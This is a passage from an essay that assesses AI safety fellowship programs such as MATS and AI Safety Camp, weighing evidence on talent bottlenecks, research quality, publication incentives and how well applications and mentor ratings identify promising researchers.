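| Screening | Employers who hire fellows spend as much on searching and choose no better than employers who don't |

These versions haven't been tested, but evaluators could collect all of this evidence within a few years. The results will be hard to interpret if a program switches between versions. If near-misses catch up after five years, its organisers can say they were aiming for speed, and if near-misses were just as fast, they can say the program helped employers choose. Either explanation may be true, but if a program picks its purpose after seeing the results, no result would count as failure. Programs could avoid this by stating their main intended effect and how they will measure it before a cohort starts.

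Some versions of the claim are close to untestable. If most of a program's value comes from one important organisation every few years, no realistic sample will show whether the program led to its founding, and a funder has to rely on detailed accounts from founders. Kidd goes further and says that most of the impact lies in reducing existential risk, which nobody can observe directly in the near term. That is a good reason not to treat careers as the final measure of success. But if a fellowship is supposed to reduce risk by producing researchers, evaluators can still check whether it produces them.

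One commenter under the audit argued that organisers should stop worrying about whether their programs work and concentrate on improving them. "Spoiler: they work," he wrote, adding that even if they didn't, they certainly weren't hurting anyone. This argument comes closest to treating the programs' success as something no evidence could disprove. His claim that they do no harm is also doubtful, because fellowships take up months of the fellows' lives and mentors' time, which everyone in this debate considers scarce.

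### Does the field need more junior researchers?

An extra researcher adds little if nobody has room to employ one. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published writing on hiring in the field. She found strong pipelines for young technical researchers, but shortages of senior researchers who can mentor them, especially research managers, and of experienced operations staff and grantmakers. Fellowships select strongly for research skills, so people suited to those other roles often struggle to get in.

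MATS's own interviews support this. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Even when they had money, many technical organisations couldn't absorb the talented juniors who were arriving, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. So they hired mainly people who needed little supervision. Teichman reported interviewees' impressions and did not count vacancies. Still, MATS trains mostly junior people and has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to place them.

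If the number of supervisors limits the number of jobs, my invented example of 145 jobs is closer to reality than one where every new researcher adds a job to the total.

Fellowships would then mostly change who gets hired. This fits with employers telling Teichman that they trusted direct experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague they knew, more than interviews or publications. Screening is a large part of a fellowship's purpose for some employers, who even wanted four-week work trials that would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though they would reduce research output.

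A decent counterargument is that senior researchers were once junior, so a field that trains fewer newcomers now will have fewer mentors later. But newcomers need time to become mentors, which fits poorly with Kidd's view that only a few years remain. On his timeline, the fellows who matter most are those who can lead projects soon.

The number of applicants doesn't settle the matter. A commenter under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that if 300 to 500 people apply for each position, employers must be passing over many similarly capable people, some of whom eventually give up and leave. But Żurek notes that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Thomas-Walters suggests checking how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. She had seen no public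 test of this kind.

The organisations Teichman interviewed expected that, within two to five years, AI would leave them needing fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with good research judgement. Teichman reports that senior engineers already get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and end up with software that someone has to rewrite. He concludes that automation may raise the standard that human researchers have to meet. For now, though, technical teams mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda.

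So the field may still need new researchers, but it will probably have less use for people who can only carry out a mentor's plan. Employers told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether a fellow can do more than that.

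## Does the claim excuse weak research?

If people matter more than papers, organisers can always describe a poor paper as practice. In January 2024, a public argument about AI Safety Camp was largely about whether that excuse was good enough. The camp was running its ninth edition without funding, with 130 participants on 26 projects, and its organisers said it would probably end unless they raised at least $28,000.

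### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He thought this was poor for a program whose previous edition had 52 participants. He also objected that Arb's assessment counted new researchers. Because impact is heavy-tailed, he wanted to measure the total value of the research instead. He thought the camp itself had produced little, so an evaluator should count what its recent alumni went on to produce, but he said he had no time to do this.

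Linda Linsefors answered that the camp's own projects were a bad measure, because most of its value came from the skills people gained. She said many alumni had published a lot since, including Marius Hobbhahn. She thought Kwa's alternative was reasonable but much more work. She agreed that a lack of very successful alumni would have counted heavily against the camp, but said she didn't know how much the successful ones had needed it.

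Remmelt Ellen, the other organiser, wrote that the camp had never aimed at prestigious venues, though some papers had come out anyway. He pointed to about 50 research outputs, including forum posts, and invited critics to judge the thinking in them. But he accepted papers as a sanity check, and said a fall in publications, grants and jobs from one edition to the next would have worried him.

Ellen had a point about venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even experienced machine learning researchers have largely given up journals for preprint servers, where they can post a paper without waiting for reviewers. Kwa replied that peer review is still a basic check that work is new, clear and competent. He also rated one of the camp's forum posts, on a subject he knew, a bit below a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks and that he thought not quite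 good enough to publish. He guessed that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member put it at 12 to 15 and added that they were beginners who spent much of that time learning. The post isn't a bad result for part-time beginners.

The paper count was weaker evidence than Kwa made it sound. A researcher at Apollo, who had donated €5,000 to the camp, pointed out that the camp's list had only eight papers. Six came from the first four years and two from the next two, so one more paper in the later period would have made the yearly rates equal. The researcher's camp project was also continuing at Apollo as proprietary work, which a count of papers would have missed.

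A more serious criticism, unrelated to papers, came from an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, who judged the camp's research leads and their plans directly, disliked almost all of them, and recommended against a grant. The evaluator thought that earlier camps had been worth funding, but that their record was no longer a good guide because the camp was starting to rely more on its leads, who had become markedly worse. If that is right, it also weakens the training defence, because participants learn by working on the lead's project. Arb's search of alumni careers can't settle this, since it covered only the fourth to sixth camps.

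Linsefors said she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might reduce risk, and no large downside. She wanted people to follow their own ideas because the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. She also said participants were adults who could read a plan and decide for themselves. This is a fair case for exploration, but it makes the research important again. If the camp is valuable partly because it tries ideas other programs would reject, someone has to find out whether any of those ideas were good.

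### When later work is a defence

A weak first project doesn't matter much if it leads to strong work later. But organisers can only use that defence if somebody counts the later work and the program helped produce it.

Kwa was right that counting researchers can be very misleading. Suppose ten alumni become safety researchers. Nine each produce work worth 1 unit of value, and the tenth produces work worth 91. If the nine needed the camp but the tenth didn't, the camp added nine researchers and 9 units. If only the tenth needed it, the camp added one researcher and 91 units. Counting researchers makes the camp look nine times better in the first case, though it did about ten times as much good in the second.

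But total value depends a lot on luck. If one participant in 100 goes on to do outstanding work, a camp of 52 people has a 59% chance of producing no one who does, and two such camps in a row still have a 35% chance. The two years of alumni that Kwa proposed to look at would therefore be too few to conclude that the camp had failed.

Nobody has measured how much of the impact comes from a few fellows. A MATS staff member found it plausible that one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact of the summer 2023 program. Citation counts are weak evidence of a similar pattern. Among fellows who left after the main phase of the fifth program, MATS lists a median of one paper but an average of 41.7 citations. A typical first paper gets far fewer, so a handful of papers probably account for most of the total. Some of those citations will also be due to a well-known mentor's name on the paper.

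Even if alumni do well later, they might have learned more from a better project. How much that matters depends on what the program is for. A clumsy project may be enough to draw an outsider into the field. But it is a bad test of research ability, because if it fails, nobody, including a potential employer, can tell whether the person or the plan was at fault.

### Complaints about newer papers

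Later critics criticized better-funded programs. One argued that two papers from a single round of the Anthropic Fellows program were not mainly about AI safety. The first found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer. The second introduced a way to train models on tasks without labelled answers, which the critic thought would mostly make them more capable. A defender replied that research often departs from its plan, and was not bothered if one project in six turned out not to be about safety and another one in six served both safety and capabilities. The defender also asked whether fellows who had found something interesting after months of work should really publish nothing.

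The usual defence is that people matter more than papers, which AI Safety Camp's organisers said to explain why there were few papers. In that last question, the focus on people instead becomes a reason to publish a paper that may not help with safety, because the fellows need something to show.

One MATS mentor worried about the same incentive. At a recent poster session, the mentor thought a large majority of the projects were shallow, though deep work is hard to finish in three months. Mentors may want fellows to think carefully, but fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can quickly recognise as achievements. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing only some blog posts, and felt that it had encouraged deeper thinking afterwards. That impression of the projects came from a quick look at posters, but if it is accurate,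 a program that requires a paper from everyone could get more presentable research and train worse researchers.

Other people in the field disagree about what is scarce. One argued that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can run experiments well. Teichman heard much the same from technical teams.

Some critics doubt the quality of the fellows as well as their papers. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has said that half of those finishing a MATS program couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. An alumnus of the fourth and eighth programs called this somewhat true, but thought most fellows were very worried about that risk. The alumnus had met fewer very impressive and very incompetent people in the eighth program than in the fourth. Someone replied that the early groups may have varied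 more and so produced more people at the very top.

Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth program to the ninth, according to MATS. That doesn't settle the question, because if a few people account for most of the value, a program could easily lose its best two or three without much change in the average.

### Why fellows need papers

The winter 2023–24 MATS program lasted only ten weeks, and at the end over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Many of those who stayed for the extension said that when the main program ended, they had just begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Some said they produced legible work only during the extension.

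Although 75% of extension fellows published something, not all of them had written a paper. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but describes this in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who had published, which would be 43% of the group. Either way, about half had a paper that had passed peer review within nine months of the main program.

A paper doesn't guarantee a job. MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 extension fellows, and three of those 18 were unemployed five months after the extension ended. Still, a modest early paper can get someone into a better program, which may be its most useful effect. MATS asks applicants about their research experience, and some AI Safety Camp participants have gone on to MATS. For this purpose, the camp's work only needs to be good enough to show that the person can finish something.

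It may be getting harder for a paper to show what a fellow can do. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where researchers present work on how models function internally, more than doubled in the seven months between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The organisers thought a noticeable share resembled careless AI-generated text. Although they were experts in the subject, they sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. When anyone can generate a paper that looks competent, employers have more reason to ask the mentor what the fellow did.

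Publishing a paper also trains fellows, because they have to run missing experiments, answer reviewers and explain the result to strangers. A program that treats the paper as an afterthought may leave out the part of research that its fellows most need to practise.

### Can a fellowship tell who is good at research?

Fit-testing requires someone to judge the work, and experienced people often judge newcomers badly. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes data from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time and rated how promising each seemed now.

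The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the early impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the changes had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.37, and most ratings lay between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of these people moved by more than a point. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The numbers are rough because the researcher guessed the early ratings in hindsight. They also reflect impressions from meetings, whereas a fellowship gives a mentor months to form an impression.

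Months may not be enough to judge someone either. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to see than what they already know. Their results also depended on whether they came to the office and how much attention she gave them.

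Barnes had once failed such a test herself. She spent most of a research internship stuck on what she thought was a problem with an algorithm but was really her own bug, and concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research. In a comment under *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, another researcher described being fairly mediocre in three safety internships before finding that interpretability was a good fit. So testing fit may sometimes require the repeat fellowships that Clay thought inefficient.

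MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of an unsigned analysis from May 2026, compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Application features explained 8% of the variance in ratings between fellows in the seventh program, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The text under these figures describes them all as less than 25%, but only the seventh program's figure is.

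Each group had only 55 to 67 fellows, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller numbers for two of the three. MATS appears to have used about five features for the seventh program and nine for the others. In groups this small, random numbers in place of those features would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance on average. By that standard, the applications didn't help predict how fellows in the seventh program would do, and helped modestly for the other two.

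The data also covers only people who got in, which makes applications look less useful than they are. A coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, and the analysis recommends relying on it less or dropping it. That could be a mistake, because the test may have kept out people who couldn't have done the work. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the fellows MATS accepted had perfect scores on the test, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't distinguish between people with perfect scores.

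Reviewers also grade the fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with the mentors' ratings, using a correlation that would be 1 if the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth programs. The correlation between plan grades and whether a fellow later published was 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. The paper calls the links with publication "generally positive", which is too favorable because none of them is above 0.08.

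The reviewers may be grading something that mentors care less about, such as how well the fellow explains why the work would reduce risk. Or the grades may be mostly noise. MATS considers the plan when it decides who gets an extension, so if the grades are noisy, some fellows could lose the months in which they would have finished a paper.

The mentors' ratings have problems too. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in those scores. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for the rest. It would be a bit surprising if technical skill and commitment to the mission really went together so closely, though strong fellows may be strong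 at everything.

Mentors may also be too optimistic. In winter 2023–24, they thought 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team within a year. MATS later followed up on 18 extension fellows and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so.

Applications may predict ratings poorly because a fellowship reveals abilities that an application can't, which would be good evidence for both fit-testing and screening. Or the ratings may be too noisy for anything to predict them. MATS could investigate this using data it already has. Some fellows received more than one evaluation, and where these came from different people, MATS could check how well they agree. It could also check whether the ratings predict later jobs and publications better than the applications do. If they don't, employers who rely on a mentor's reference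 are learning less from it than they think.
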